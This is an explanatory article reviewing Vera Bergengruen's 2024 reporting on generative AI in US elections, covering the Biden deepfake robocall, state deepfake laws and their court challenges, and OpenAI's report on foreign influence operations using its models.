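# Vera Bergengruen's Reporting on AI, Disinformation and Deepfakes in Politics

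## Bergengruen's work and the fears about AI before the 2024 elections

Vera Bergengruen is a Washington journalist who covers national security for The Wall Street Journal. In 2024, while at TIME, she wrote three news reports about elections and generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. That year's presidential election was the first in the United States since such software had become widely available. Hoptown Chronicle's *States rush to combat AI threat to elections* described fears of a barrage of political deepfakes, which are realistic audio, video or images made or altered with AI to show people saying or doing things they did not.

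Bergengruen is from Uruguay and grew up in Chile, Germany, Mexico and Miami, according to Bloomberg CityLab's short biography, *Vera Bergengruen*. She began at the Miami Herald and its parent company, McClatchy, where she covered subjects from hurricanes to Congress and the Defense Department and was part of the team whose Panama Papers investigation won a Pulitzer Prize in 2017. At BuzzFeed News she covered the Pentagon and did investigative work, some of it on Russian spies. She then became a senior correspondent at TIME, covering the overlap of national security, technology and politics. Her cover stories there came from Argentina, El Salvador and Ukraine, the last about the country as an "AI war lab".

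The Journal announced her hiring on 12 September 2024, in a staff memo that appears in Roush's *WSJ hires Bergengruen as DC reporter* (2024). She was to start the following Monday, so she had left TIME about seven weeks before the 5 November election, and her work there could not assess how AI affected the result. Another reporter wrote the magazine's assessment of AI's role. Chow's *AI's Underwhelming Impact On the 2024 Elections* (2024) was published on 30 October, six days before the vote, so it could not cover the outcome either.

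Her three reports of 2024 are these:

- 21 February, Bergengruen's *Hackers Could Use ChatGPT to Target 2024 Elections*: the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike warns that AI tools will help a wider range of attackers to go after elections.
- 23 April, *States Scramble to Block AI Election Meddling*, which the magazine also ran as TIME's *States Race To Counter AI Fakes Before the 2024 Election*: state officials and legislators write laws against deceptive AI content.
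- 30 May, TIME's *OpenAI Says Russia, China, and Israel Are Using Its Tools for Foreign Influence Campaigns*: the maker of ChatGPT describes five covert campaigns that it says it found and removed.

Bergengruen's work on AI and elections is a small body of news reporting, and the companies and officials she quotes make most of the claims in it. She wrote mostly about other subjects. Her TIME author page, *Vera Bergengruen*, lists fifteen items between 15 April and 29 August 2024, and only two concern generative AI and elections. The others include interviews with two presidents, a feature on political violence and a report on a facial-recognition company's expansion into Latin America.

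### Disinformation without AI

She had covered older forms of deception before she turned to AI. The Journal's memo lists influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them, among the things she exposed at TIME. OpenAI uses nearly the same definition, according to Michigan Public (2024), but adds that the people responsible may hide their aims as well as their identity. In 2023, a TIME politics newsletter also pointed readers to her detailed description of Vladimir Putin's propaganda machine. Disinformation is false or misleading content that people spread with intent to deceive, while misinformation is false content whatever the intent.

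Other coverage in TIME shows some of what reporters on this beat already knew. In early 2023, the magazine reviewed a year of Kremlin propaganda about Ukraine, beginning with a deepfake video that hackers had posted three weeks into the invasion. In it, President Volodymyr Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to lay down their weapons. The video was crude, Ukrainian television showed it only briefly, and the real Zelensky dismissed it as a "childish provocation".

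Simpler material seems to have done better. Pro-Kremlin operatives forged documents and circulated videos with fake BBC and Al Jazeera news tickers. They also ran War on Fakes, a Telegram channel that posed as a fact-checker and gathered more than 750,000 followers. Prominent right-wing figures in the United States repeated the false Russian claim that American-funded laboratories in Ukraine were making bioweapons. Andy Carvin of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, oversaw the research behind the article. He told the magazine that changing people's minds is much harder than sowing doubt or fear. If he is right, a fake can be useful without convincing anyone of a particular claim, and its technical quality matters less than one might expect.

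A cheap fake is misleading media made without AI, for example by cutting, slowing or mislabelling real footage. Official usage does not always distinguish cheap fakes from deepfakes. In its *Forfeiture Order* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast services in the United States, used a dictionary definition of "deepfake" that covers any image or recording convincingly altered to misrepresent a person. The definition does not mention AI, so it would include a skilful cheap fake.

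Election workers were also targets of phishing, emails that trick people into handing over passwords or data, before ChatGPT was released. TIME covered these attacks in October 2022 in *Election Workers in Battleground States Face Surge of Cyberattacks*, which Bergengruen's February 2024 report links to. The security company Trellix told the magazine that malicious emails to county election workers in Pennsylvania had risen by more than 546% in six months, to 7,555. In Arizona, they rose from 617 in the first quarter of 2022 to 2,246 in the third. In one Pennsylvania scheme, attackers used a genuine 2018 email thread between an election worker and a contractor who handled absentee-ballot applications, because the familiar names made the trick more likely to work.

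Trellix sells protection against such attacks, and its figures count attempts rather than break-ins. In the same month, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, judged that attempts to compromise election infrastructure were unlikely to cause large-scale disruption or prevent voting. Still, attackers were using these methods. It was unclear in 2024 how much generative AI would add, either by producing the same material faster or by making new kinds of deception possible.

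### Campaigns try the technology

The first uses of AI to cause alarm in the presidential race came from American campaigns. In April 2023, on the day President Joe Biden announced that he was running again, the Republican National Committee (RNC) responded with a thirty-second advertisement. It depicted a second Biden term of rising crime, open borders, war with China and economic collapse. The Council on Foreign Relations blog post *Artificial Intelligence Enters the Political Arena* called it the first national campaign advertisement made entirely of AI-generated images.

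The advertisement was only mildly deceptive, because the RNC was open about its use of AI and the scenes showed a hypothetical future rather than events that had supposedly happened. Campaigns had also used misleading pictures before. CFR cites research on John McCain's attack advertisements against Barack Obama, which used images that seemed to have been chosen or manipulated to darken Obama's skin. The ease of making such pictures was new, as was the lack of rules for them.

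Representative Yvette Clarke of New York responded with a bill to require disclosure of AI-generated content in political advertisements. Disclosure, however, protects only the viewers who see it. In another of CFR's examples, a fake video of Biden announcing a military draft for Ukraine appeared on Twitter in January 2023 with a caption describing it as an AI "imagination", but the caption was soon lost as people shared the clip. AI-generated attack advertisements were no longer a novelty by August 2026, when Axios' *Michigan confronts AI election deepfakes* (2026) described them as "rampant" ahead of the midterm elections.

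In June 2023 the rapid-response team of Ron DeSantis, the Florida governor who was running against Donald Trump for the Republican nomination, posted a video on Twitter attacking Trump for his supposed support of Anthony Fauci, whom many Republicans disliked for his part in the government's response to COVID-19. The video included a collage of six pictures of the two men. Three were real photos from March 2020. The other three, which showed Trump and Fauci embracing, appeared to come from an AI image generator. Unlike the RNC, the campaign did not disclose any use of AI. The news agency AFP was the first to identify the images, according to Michigan Public's *DeSantis campaign shares apparent AI-generated fake images of Trump and Fauci*. The hair had a strange texture, the hands and arms looked wrong, and the lettering on the White House backdrop was nonsense.

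Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, thought mixing real and fake pictures was "particularly sneaky", because the real ones lent credibility to the fakes. He also expected the visible flaws to disappear as the software improved. Once people know that convincing fakes circulate, a politician can also more easily dismiss a genuine recording as fake, even if nobody has faked the event it records. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend.

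Trump's allies protested, and Senator J.D. Vance called the images "completely unacceptable". A person with knowledge of the DeSantis operation responded that the video was a social media post, not an advertisement, and that Trump's side had been posting fakes too. The second point was fair, since a month earlier Trump had shared a spoof of DeSantis's campaign launch with what seemed to be AI imitations of several voices, including those of DeSantis, Elon Musk and Adolf Hitler. But that recording also featured Satan, so nobody was likely to think it was real, whereas the fake Fauci pictures appeared alongside genuine photographs of him with Trump.

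The first point matters more in practice, because a disclosure rule that applies only to advertisements does not cover a post like this one. The platform then decides whether to remove, label, limit or allow the post, a process called content moderation. The platforms' rules were uneven. According to CFR, Meta had banned deepfakes but would not fact-check politicians, while TikTok banned deepfakes of private individuals but allowed many of those of public figures.

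### The New Hampshire robocall

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of potential voters there received a robocall, an automated call that plays a recording. A voice like Biden's told them, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." In fact, people who vote in the primary can still vote in November. This case did more than any other to turn worry into action. Michigan Public's *AI fakes raise election risks as lawmakers and tech companies scramble* (2024) presented the call as a sign of what deepfakes could do to elections.

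Steve Kramer, a longtime political consultant, was responsible, and the FCC's order describes what he did in detail. He wrote the script himself and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. At 8:57 on the Saturday morning, he emailed it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician who knew how to use AI tools. The magician ran the script through ElevenLabs' voice software and sent back two versions at 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150 on Kramer's behalf.

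The rest of the scheme used older methods. Biden was not on the ballot, because the national party had taken away New Hampshire's early place in the calendar, and local Democrats were urging people to write in his name. Kramer looked up the treasurer of that write-in effort, a former chair of the state party, in public campaign-finance filings. He gave a calling company, Voice Broadcasting, a list of likely Democratic voters and told it to display the treasurer's number as the caller ID, a practice known as spoofing. By 7:12 that evening the company had placed 9,581 calls.

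Kramer told investigators that people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer calls from a local number. The cloned voice made the news, but it was only part of the deception. The spoofing also exposed the scheme quickly. Puzzled recipients called the number back and interrupted the dinner of the former chair, who reported the calls to the state attorney general's office the next morning. Kramer kept quiet until the magician went public on 23 February, and accepted responsibility three days later. Bergengruen's first report had come out on 21 February, before the public knew who had made the call.

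Regulators acted faster than the courts. On 8 February 2024 the FCC confirmed that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. In September it fined Kramer $6 million, with one commissioner dissenting. The fine was for falsifying the caller ID, so the same law would have applied if he had hired a human impressionist. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was serious. Lingo Telecom, which had carried calls onto the telephone network, had agreed in August to pay $1 million.

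In the criminal case, a Belknap County jury acquitted Kramer on all charges on 13 June 2025, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported. He had faced 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 lesser counts of impersonating a candidate. Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* reports Kramer's argument that the suppression law did not apply because the primary was a meaningless straw poll that the national party had not sanctioned. His lawyers added that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate in that contest. Kramer testified that he had meant the message as a wake-up call about AI, "my one good deed this year". He told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC.

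Kramer's acquittal did not settle the civil case against him, which required less proof. The League of Women Voters, a voting-rights organisation, had sued in March 2024 together with three New Hampshire voters. Kramer never appeared in court to defend himself. In October 2025 a magistrate judge recommended judgment against him on all four counts, under the Voting Rights Act, the federal law on automated calls and two state election laws, with $7,500 for each voter. The Laconia Daily Sun reported that the district judge, Steven McAuliffe, accepted the recommendation. The League welcomed a permanent order against similar calls by Kramer and called the ruling a critical precedent. That description is generous for a default judgment, in which the court accepts the plaintiffs' factual allegations because nobody contests them. A lawyer for the plaintiffs told Insurance Journal (2025) that Kramer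 planned to defy this order as well. The settlement with Voice Broadcasting and its sister company, Life Corporation, may matter more in practice. According to the League's history of the case, the two firms agreed to a compliance plan to stop misleading robocalls of this kind.

None of these proceedings established whether the call kept anyone from voting. The FCC had to show only that Kramer intended to defraud or cause harm, and the Voting Rights Act forbids attempting to intimidate voters as well as intimidating them. Kramer told an interviewer that he had not suppressed turnout, and Fortune (2024) reported that he pointed to Biden's easy win as a write-in candidate. That proves little, since Biden could have won easily even if some of his supporters stayed home. There is little evidence about individual listeners, but the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report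 and Recommendation* (2025) records that the three voters who sued all realised the voice was not Biden's, and all voted.

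## Warnings from security firms and state election officials

One American consultant was behind the New Hampshire robocall. In her February report, Bergengruen wrote about other attackers, including hackers linked to foreign governments and "hacktivists", who attack computer systems for political causes. CrowdStrike had forecast in its annual threat report that adversaries were "highly likely" to use AI tools in information operations against the 2024 elections. It thought partisans inside the countries holding elections were also "likely" to use AI to make disinformation for their own circles.

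Adam Meyers, the company's head of counter-adversary operations, told TIME that AI could be a "huge factor" in a year when half the world's population was due to vote. He said it would "democratize" high-quality disinformation campaigns and speed up cyberattacks if state-linked hackers kept getting better at using it. He expected the problem to get worse during the year.

CrowdStrike's evidence was much narrower than its forecast. Its analysts had detected AI use through comments in attackers' scripts, like those ChatGPT adds when it writes code. Those comments suggest that a hacker had help with programming, but they are not evidence of propaganda or fake recordings. The article's other examples from CrowdStrike included a Yemeni group that claimed to have attacked a US airport and an Indonesian group that claimed to have stolen the data of 790,000 American doctors. Both groups were retaliating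 for American support of Israel, and the article does not connect either attack with AI or an election. The forecast was also very easy to fulfil, since a single covert campaign with AI-written posts would have made it true.

Microsoft reported that state-backed hackers from China, Iran and Russia were using OpenAI's large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, to refine scripts and improve their targeting, though it had mostly seen experiments. Attackers working with Russian military intelligence had asked about satellite communications and radar imaging. A China-linked group known as Salmon Typhoon had translated technical papers, looked up public information about intelligence agencies and got help with code. None of this concerned elections, and Microsoft had not yet found any "significant attacks" that used the models it monitored. It could not rule out attacks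 that used other companies' models. Microsoft also had some reason to play down the danger because it was a major investor in OpenAI. CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers, so it had reason to exaggerate the threat.

The article's only figures about an actual election came from Trellix, which also supplied the 2022 phishing figures. Its analysts recorded 1,758 detections of malicious activity in Taiwan on 11 January 2024 and more than 4,300 on 12 January, the day before the island voted. Detections then dropped sharply. The analysts suspected attackers linked to China and thought the timing pointed to "a goal of influencing election outcomes".

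These numbers, like the phishing figures, count attempts, and the article does not show that the attackers used AI, though the timing is suspicious. Bergengruen presented the figures as an example of disruption that "these attacks" had already caused. Because the article is about ChatGPT, a hasty reader could easily assume the attacks used AI. She was more careful about the attacks' effect on elections, writing that it was not clear to what extent they would succeed in influencing them.

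### The states' measures

The April report relied mainly on state election officials. Maggie Toulouse Oliver, New Mexico's secretary of state, told TIME that she had an "oh crap, this is happening" moment at a 2023 election security conference where deepfakes were the main topic. Steve Hobbs, who holds the same office in Washington state, had waited for the federal government to act. "But they weren't," he said. "So we did it at the state level."

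The Voting Rights Lab, a group that tracks voting legislation, counted more than 100 bills in 39 state legislatures with provisions against AI-made election disinformation. The count includes both bills that passed and bills that were only introduced, so it is a better measure of legislators' interest than of law. Sixteen states approved such bills in 2024, bringing the number with restrictions to 20, according to *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025), an analysis by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank.

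Bergengruen described measures in six states. The table combines her account with effective dates from WashU Law's *Regulating AI in Political Media*, a list of state statutes.

| State | Main provisions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | Campaigns must disclose AI in their ads; using AI content to deceive voters intentionally is a crime | Enacted March 2024, in effect from 15 May |
| Wisconsin | $1,000 fine for campaign-affiliated groups that leave out an AI disclaimer | Enacted and in effect from March 2024 |
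| Florida | Disclaimer on political ads made wholly or partly with generative AI | Awaiting signature in April 2024, in effect from 1 July |
| Washington | Advertisers must disclose AI content; candidates it targets can sue for damages | Passed May 2023 |
| Minnesota | Ban on deepfakes meant to hurt a candidate within 90 days of an election | Enacted May 2023, expanded 2024 |
| Arizona | Proposed right for candidates to sue creators of "digital impersonations" | Under debate in April 2024; two deepfake laws in effect from 4 June |

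A disclosure rule lets a campaign show voters a completely invented scene if it carries the right label, while a ban can apply even to a labelled fake. Wisconsin's fine does not apply to groups without ties to a campaign, so they are free to spread the same material. A right to sue leaves enforcement to the candidate harmed by the fake, who may not get a judgment until long after the vote. Florida's bill was waiting for the signature of Governor DeSantis, whose presidential campaign had posted the fake Fauci pictures.

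Officials did not pretend that any of this would be sufficient. Toulouse Oliver said New Mexico had focused on malicious intent because of the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech, and hoped that the law would at least catch the worst violators. Hobbs noted that Washington's law did little against foreign governments. Steve Simon, Minnesota's secretary of state, was "cautiously optimistic", and saw AI as a way to amplify existing threats rather than as a new threat in itself. Several states were also spending money on public awareness, since someone can make a fake in a few clicks while officials may need days or weeks to verify and trace it. (Simon had trained officials from all of his state's counties. The article gives their number as 50, but Minnesota has 87.)

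The officials also told Bergengruen that the bills had support from both parties. The three she quotes are all Democrats, but later votes are consistent with their claim. R Street found that 83% of the votes legislators cast on such bills in five states in early 2025 were in favour. Nearly all of the opposition came from Republicans.

### Ambiguity and enforcement

Bergengruen added that experts thought some of the bills' language was legally ambiguous and might be hard to enforce. She did not name the experts or give an example, but their warning has held up well.

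State legislators continued to pass laws on election deepfakes. According to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, a press release from a consumer advocacy group that supports these laws, five states had them before 2024 and 25 did after Montana passed its law in 2025. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31 in June 2026. Of these, 28 required disclosure, while Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even with a warning, as a University of Denver scholar explained in Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). Courts had permanently blocked California's and Hawaii's laws, which left 29 in effect in August 2026, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). Congress had still not set a national standard.

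Even specialists disagree about what some of these laws do. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, an overview from mid-2026, lists Oregon among the states with a complete ban, and R Street called California's law a prohibition, but neither state is among the three that the national conference counts as having bans. A campaign volunteer who wants to share a funny video therefore has little chance of being sure what the law allows. The required state of mind also varies. Some states require proof of intent to deceive, while in others it is enough that the person sharing a fake should have known it was fake.

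Defining AI is another difficulty. Powers Gardner and Cleland (2026), in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, argue that a narrow definition lets a deceiver tell the same lie with a different tool, while a broad one can cover ordinary photo editing or even autocomplete. They would rather punish specific kinds of election deception, whatever the technology. The argument is persuasive for cheap fakes, which a law limited to AI does not cover.

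States have started to enforce the laws, with modest results. By early November 2026, Maryland officials had received five complaints under their new law and found one violation, an advertisement that gave voters wrong information, according to WCBM's *Maryland election officials report few AI deepfakes, but law has limits* (2026). Axios' *AI deepfakes test Oregon election law* (2026) reported that Oregon was investigating a man named Lockwood over AI campaign ads that August. He faced a fine of up to $10,000 and said the ads were too outlandish for anyone to mistake for real. In the New Hampshire robocall case, the authorities had relied on older laws.

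Franz and Ridout (2026) found in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* that many of the ads did not disclose their use of AI, which they blamed on the patchwork of state laws. Goldin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *AI ads are popular in the 2026 midterms* that AI ads still lacked disclosures despite state laws. An undisclosed ad may be legal, because some states have no such law and many laws apply only in the last 90 days before a vote or only to deceptive content.

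Where a law does apply, the penalty may be trivial. Michigan's fine is up to $250 for a first offence and $1,000 for later ones, according to Bridge Michigan. Franz and Ridout's figures work out at nearly half a million dollars per ad, so an advertiser spending that much could treat the fine as a minor expense. Walker (2026) reported in *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* that some candidates had turned to their own lawyers instead.

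### The free-speech objection

The First Amendment has no general exception for false speech, but governments can punish narrower categories of it, such as fraud and defamation. A law that restricts political speech because of its content must usually pass strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

FIRE, a free-speech group, argues against the deepfake laws in *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*. Candidates can already sue over defamatory lies, FIRE argues, and a new law mostly adds a way to harass opponents. No reliable technology can detect whether AI made a recording, so a candidate can file complaints about any material they dislike and make it too expensive for critics to speak. FIRE and R Street also worry that labels will backfire, because voters who come to expect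 a warning on fakes may trust deceptive material that carries none.

The states reply that their laws cover deliberate deception, not satire. According to the October 2024 order in *Kohls v. Bonta*, California defended one of its laws as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, with a safe harbour for parody. Hawaii argued that deepfakes are so realistic, memorable and quick to spread that a correction comes too late. I think this is the states' best argument only if they can also show why existing remedies fail, which they have so far had trouble doing in court.

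### California, Hawaii and Montana

The California case began in July 2024, when Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". He labelled it as parody. Governor Gavin Newsom denounced the video and signed two bills on 17 September. AB 2655 would have made large platforms block or label deceptive election content. AB 2839 allowed lawsuits against people who shared such content, and protected satirists only if they included a disclaimer.

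Kohls sued within minutes, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. On 2 October, about a month before the presidential election, the court suspended enforcement of AB 2839, which had been in effect for 15 days.

Judge John Mendez struck down both laws in August 2025. He ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from civil liability for what users post. He declined to rule on the free-speech arguments against it, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. He ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in election integrity, as Bloomberg Government's *California Parody Labels Law Nixed Because They ‘Kill the Joke’* (2025) reported, but he found that the state could have pursued it while restricting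 speech less. He also found the law too vague. According to Kohls's lawyers, California could not say whether the video that had provoked Newsom was illegal.

California appealed in September 2025, and the plaintiffs filed their answer in March 2026. The state also has an AI Transparency Act, which requires disclosure of AI-generated images and is not specific to elections. Part of it took effect in August 2026.

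Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191 on 30 January 2026 after The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, sued. The law's restrictions were due to begin days later for that year's elections. They covered realistic AI depictions in election advertising that recklessly risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted, but exempted material with a disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. The ruling ended many legislators' hope that disclosure laws would be safer than bans. In early 2025, R Street had written that no federal court had blocked a disclosure law.

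Park's reasoning, which The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, quotes at length in *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026), shows what a state would have to prove. Hawaii did not deny that less restrictive alternatives existed, but it denied that they would work as well. The plaintiffs' expert answered that written misinformation is also convincing and quick to spread, and cited research in which crowd-sourced fact-checking reduced its reach. Hawaii's own expert agreed that media literacy helps people identify deepfakes, but said that teaching it would cost more than a ban. Park cited a Supreme Court precedent that a state may not "sacrifice speech for efficiency". Hawaii had also conceded that much of what the act restricted would already be defamation.

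She also found the act vague because speakers had to guess whether a post risked changing someone's vote, and officials could judge that risk in a way that favoured their own side. In July 2026, Hawaii passed a different law, against using deepfakes of people in ads without their consent.

Montana's case comes closest to the abuse FIRE had predicted. Accountability in State Government, a political committee, sent flyers with photos of candidates that it had altered by adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained, and the state's commissioner of political practices wrote to the committee that he was investigating, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. The possible penalties start at a $500 fine, and R Street notes that they rise to two years in prison for a third violation.

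The committee sued. Just before the August 2026 hearing, the commissioner said he would dismiss the complaints, but Judge Susan Watters did not think this ended the case. On 16 September she ruled that the law probably violated the First Amendment, and barred officials from enforcing it against the committee and its treasurer, the former legislator Dan Bartel. Lutey (2026) noted in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the order cleared the way for ads the committee and Bartel had planned for that autumn's elections. The law still applies to other campaigns in Montana.

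### Minnesota's undecided case

Minnesota's law is stricter than these and has survived so far. It criminalizes sharing a deepfake within 90 days of an election, without the consent of the person depicted and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The person sharing it must know, or have reason to know, that it is a deepfake. In 2024, the legislature extended the law to periods before party conventions and during absentee voting, and made convicted state and local candidates forfeit their office or nomination.

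Kohls also challenged this law, together with Mary Franson, a Republican state legislator who had reposted his Harris video. They lost an appeal on procedural grounds on 9 February 2026. The appeals court agreed with the trial judge that Franson, who had voted for the law, waited too long by asking for an emergency order more than sixteen months after it passed. Chief Judge Colloton (2026) wrote in *Kohls v. Ellison* that the court did not exist to "dispense guidance" on constitutional questions it had no need to decide.

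The opinion is still good evidence for Bergengruen's warning about ambiguity. Under the statute, a deepfake must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. The court held that Kohls's video was not a deepfake because he had labelled it as parody, so he could not sue. But Elon Musk had shared the video without the label, and Franson arguably committed a crime by sharing Musk's post. State officials argued that no reasonable person would believe the video even without a label, but their own expert testified that people often cannot tell whether deepfakes are real. In a petition for a rehearing, Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" was only in the video's title and that the statute has no exception for such labels. The court denied the petition.

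Minnesota submitted a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a professor, to support its view that free speech alone could not counteract deepfakes. The declaration cited a journal article that did not exist. Hancock had used ChatGPT, which made up the reference, and the judge excluded the declaration, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

Musk's company X Corp. has separately challenged Minnesota's deepfake law. Judge Laura Provinzino rejected its argument that Section 230 overrides the law, without addressing the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. In December 2025 she found that X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. X amended its complaint, and in September 2026 the state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked the court to dismiss it on similar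 grounds. More than three years after Minnesota passed the law, no court had decided whether it was constitutional.

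## What AI companies and platforms disclosed about foreign operations

Washington State's secretary of state had admitted to Bergengruen that state laws on deepfakes do little to restrain people in Moscow or Beijing. On 30 May 2024 she reported on such foreign operators, five of whose covert influence operations OpenAI had disrupted in the previous three months. Her evidence was firmer than CrowdStrike's forecast because OpenAI could see what the operators had asked its models to do. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), on which her article was based, rates each operation's reach.

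| Operation | Who ran it | Main uses of OpenAI's models | Reach (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad Grammar | Individuals from Russia | Fixing code for a Telegram bot; short comments in Russian and English | 1 |
| Doppelganger | A Russian network that the US Treasury has linked to the Kremlin | Comments in five languages; translated articles; headlines; Facebook posts | 2 |
| Spamouflage | A Chinese network that the FBI has partly traced to the Ministry of Public Security | Comments and articles in several languages; research on social media; fixing website code | 2 |
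| International Union of Virtual Media | An Iranian organisation | Articles, headlines and tags for its website | 2 |
| Zero Zeno | Stoic, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv | Comments, articles and biographies for invented people | 2 |

The ratings follow the Breakout Scale of the Brookings Institution, a think tank. Category 1 operations stay on one platform and Category 2 operations post on several, but neither kind reaches real communities outside its own network. An operation moves up the scale when real people amplify it, journalists or influencers repeat it uncritically, or it affects policy or politics. The scale measures how far material spreads, so a low rating does not mean that the few people who saw it disbelieved it.

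Operators mostly used the model for routine tasks such as translation, proofreading and help with code, and some had it change double quotation marks to single ones. They also made careless mistakes. Bad Grammar's operators posted some of the model's refusals on Telegram, and the Iranian group published a reply from the model among the tags on its website. Doppelganger put a generated comment about Ukraine on a video about Gaza. Its posts on 9GAG, a site for jokes and memes, typically received five to ten upvotes, mainly from the operation's own accounts, and between 15 and 200 downvotes.

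Some operators used AI to fake conversations. Spamouflage generated a post attacking the Chinese dissident Cai Xia and all ten replies to it. Stoic did the same with posts about the war in Gaza. Its fake accounts posed as African Americans and as students in the United States and Canada. They often replied to prominent people, sometimes off topic. One complained about Qatar "buying up" America under a post about Donald Trump's taste in music. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Meta said it had removed 510 Facebook accounts and 32 Instagram accounts tied to Stoic, TIME reported.

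Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, described the five cases as "evolution, not revolution". The operators were producing more text with fewer language errors but had not found a better way to reach people. New technology had not solved "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it", he said in WFDD's *OpenAI removes influence operations tied to Russia, China and Israel*.

TIME's headline named Israel, Russia and China as users of OpenAI's tools but omitted Iran. Bergengruen's text is more precise, describing Stoic as a private firm. OpenAI did not name a client for Stoic's campaign, so its findings are not evidence that the Israeli government was behind it, though they do not rule that out.

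### What OpenAI could not see

An AI company can see only what its own customers do, not what operators do with a competitor's model or one they run on their own computers. OpenAI also cannot see what happens to its models' output once a user copies it elsewhere. It admitted in *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) that it does not always know how people distribute this material, and it had to search for matching posts on other platforms. Some of those platforms had already disabled many of Stoic's accounts.

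OpenAI concluded that its services had not meaningfully increased the campaigns' audiences. That is plausible, since researchers had followed Spamouflage since 2019 and had rarely seen it reach real people. But this finding covers only audience size. A campaign that reaches the same small audience with half the staff still benefits, and OpenAI did not estimate how much money or labour the operators saved.

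OpenAI chose which cases to publish, and it benefited from the conclusion that it had been vigilant and its product had done little harm. Meta had come to a similar conclusion about reach on its own platforms, according to The Record's *OpenAI models used in nation-state influence campaigns, company says*. This is some corroboration, but Meta has the same kind of interest. Bergengruen correctly attributed the findings to OpenAI throughout, but she did not quote an outside researcher who might have questioned them.

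US intelligence agencies, which do not depend on one company's records, reached much the same view that September. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence wrote in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) that generative AI was improving and speeding up parts of foreign operations but had not revolutionised them. An official called the technology an "accelerant", Michigan Public reported.

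Russia had made the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video, though it had spread some of this content more widely than the rest. Iran used AI to write social media posts and fake news articles in English and Spanish. Pro-China accounts used AI-generated news anchors to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion, but the agencies did not see China using AI in operations aimed at the election's outcome. According to CyberScoop, officials thought all three countries lagged in making material that could fool detection tools. The agencies did not publish the intelligence behind these judgements, so outsiders largely have to trust them.

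### The staged videos

Some of the most conspicuous Russian fakes of that autumn seem to have used actors. They came from a campaign Microsoft named Storm-1516. Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who say they identified it first, traced at least 52 false stories to it between August 2023 and early October 2024, according to Tuquero's *Russian influence operations intensified ahead of Election Day* (2024).

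In one video, a woman said that Kamala Harris, by then the Democratic nominee, had hit her with a car in 2011. The story appeared on a website for a fictitious San Francisco television station. A second video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, opening postal ballots and ripping up those for Trump. In a third, a supposed Haitian immigrant said he would vote for Harris several times in Georgia. An American who shared the third video told CNN that a pro-Kremlin propagandist had paid him $100 to post it.

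ODNI (2024), the FBI and CISA quickly attributed both videos to Russian actors, the ballot video on 25 October and the Georgia video on 1 November. They did not mention AI in the second statement. In September, ODNI had cited the car-accident video as an example of media that Russia had staged or altered by simpler means, or had only enhanced with AI.

On 16 October, an account on X posted a four-minute clip in which a man calling himself Matthew Metro accused Harris's running mate, Tim Walz, of sexually abusing him at school. The real Matthew Metro, who attended the school where Walz taught, told reporters that he was not the man in the video and had never met Walz, according to The Washington Post's *Viral video attack on Tim Walz features fake former student* (2024). The clip attracted little attention until an anonymous account associated with the QAnon conspiracy theory reposted it several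 hours later. That post had more than 5.4 million views within 22 hours.

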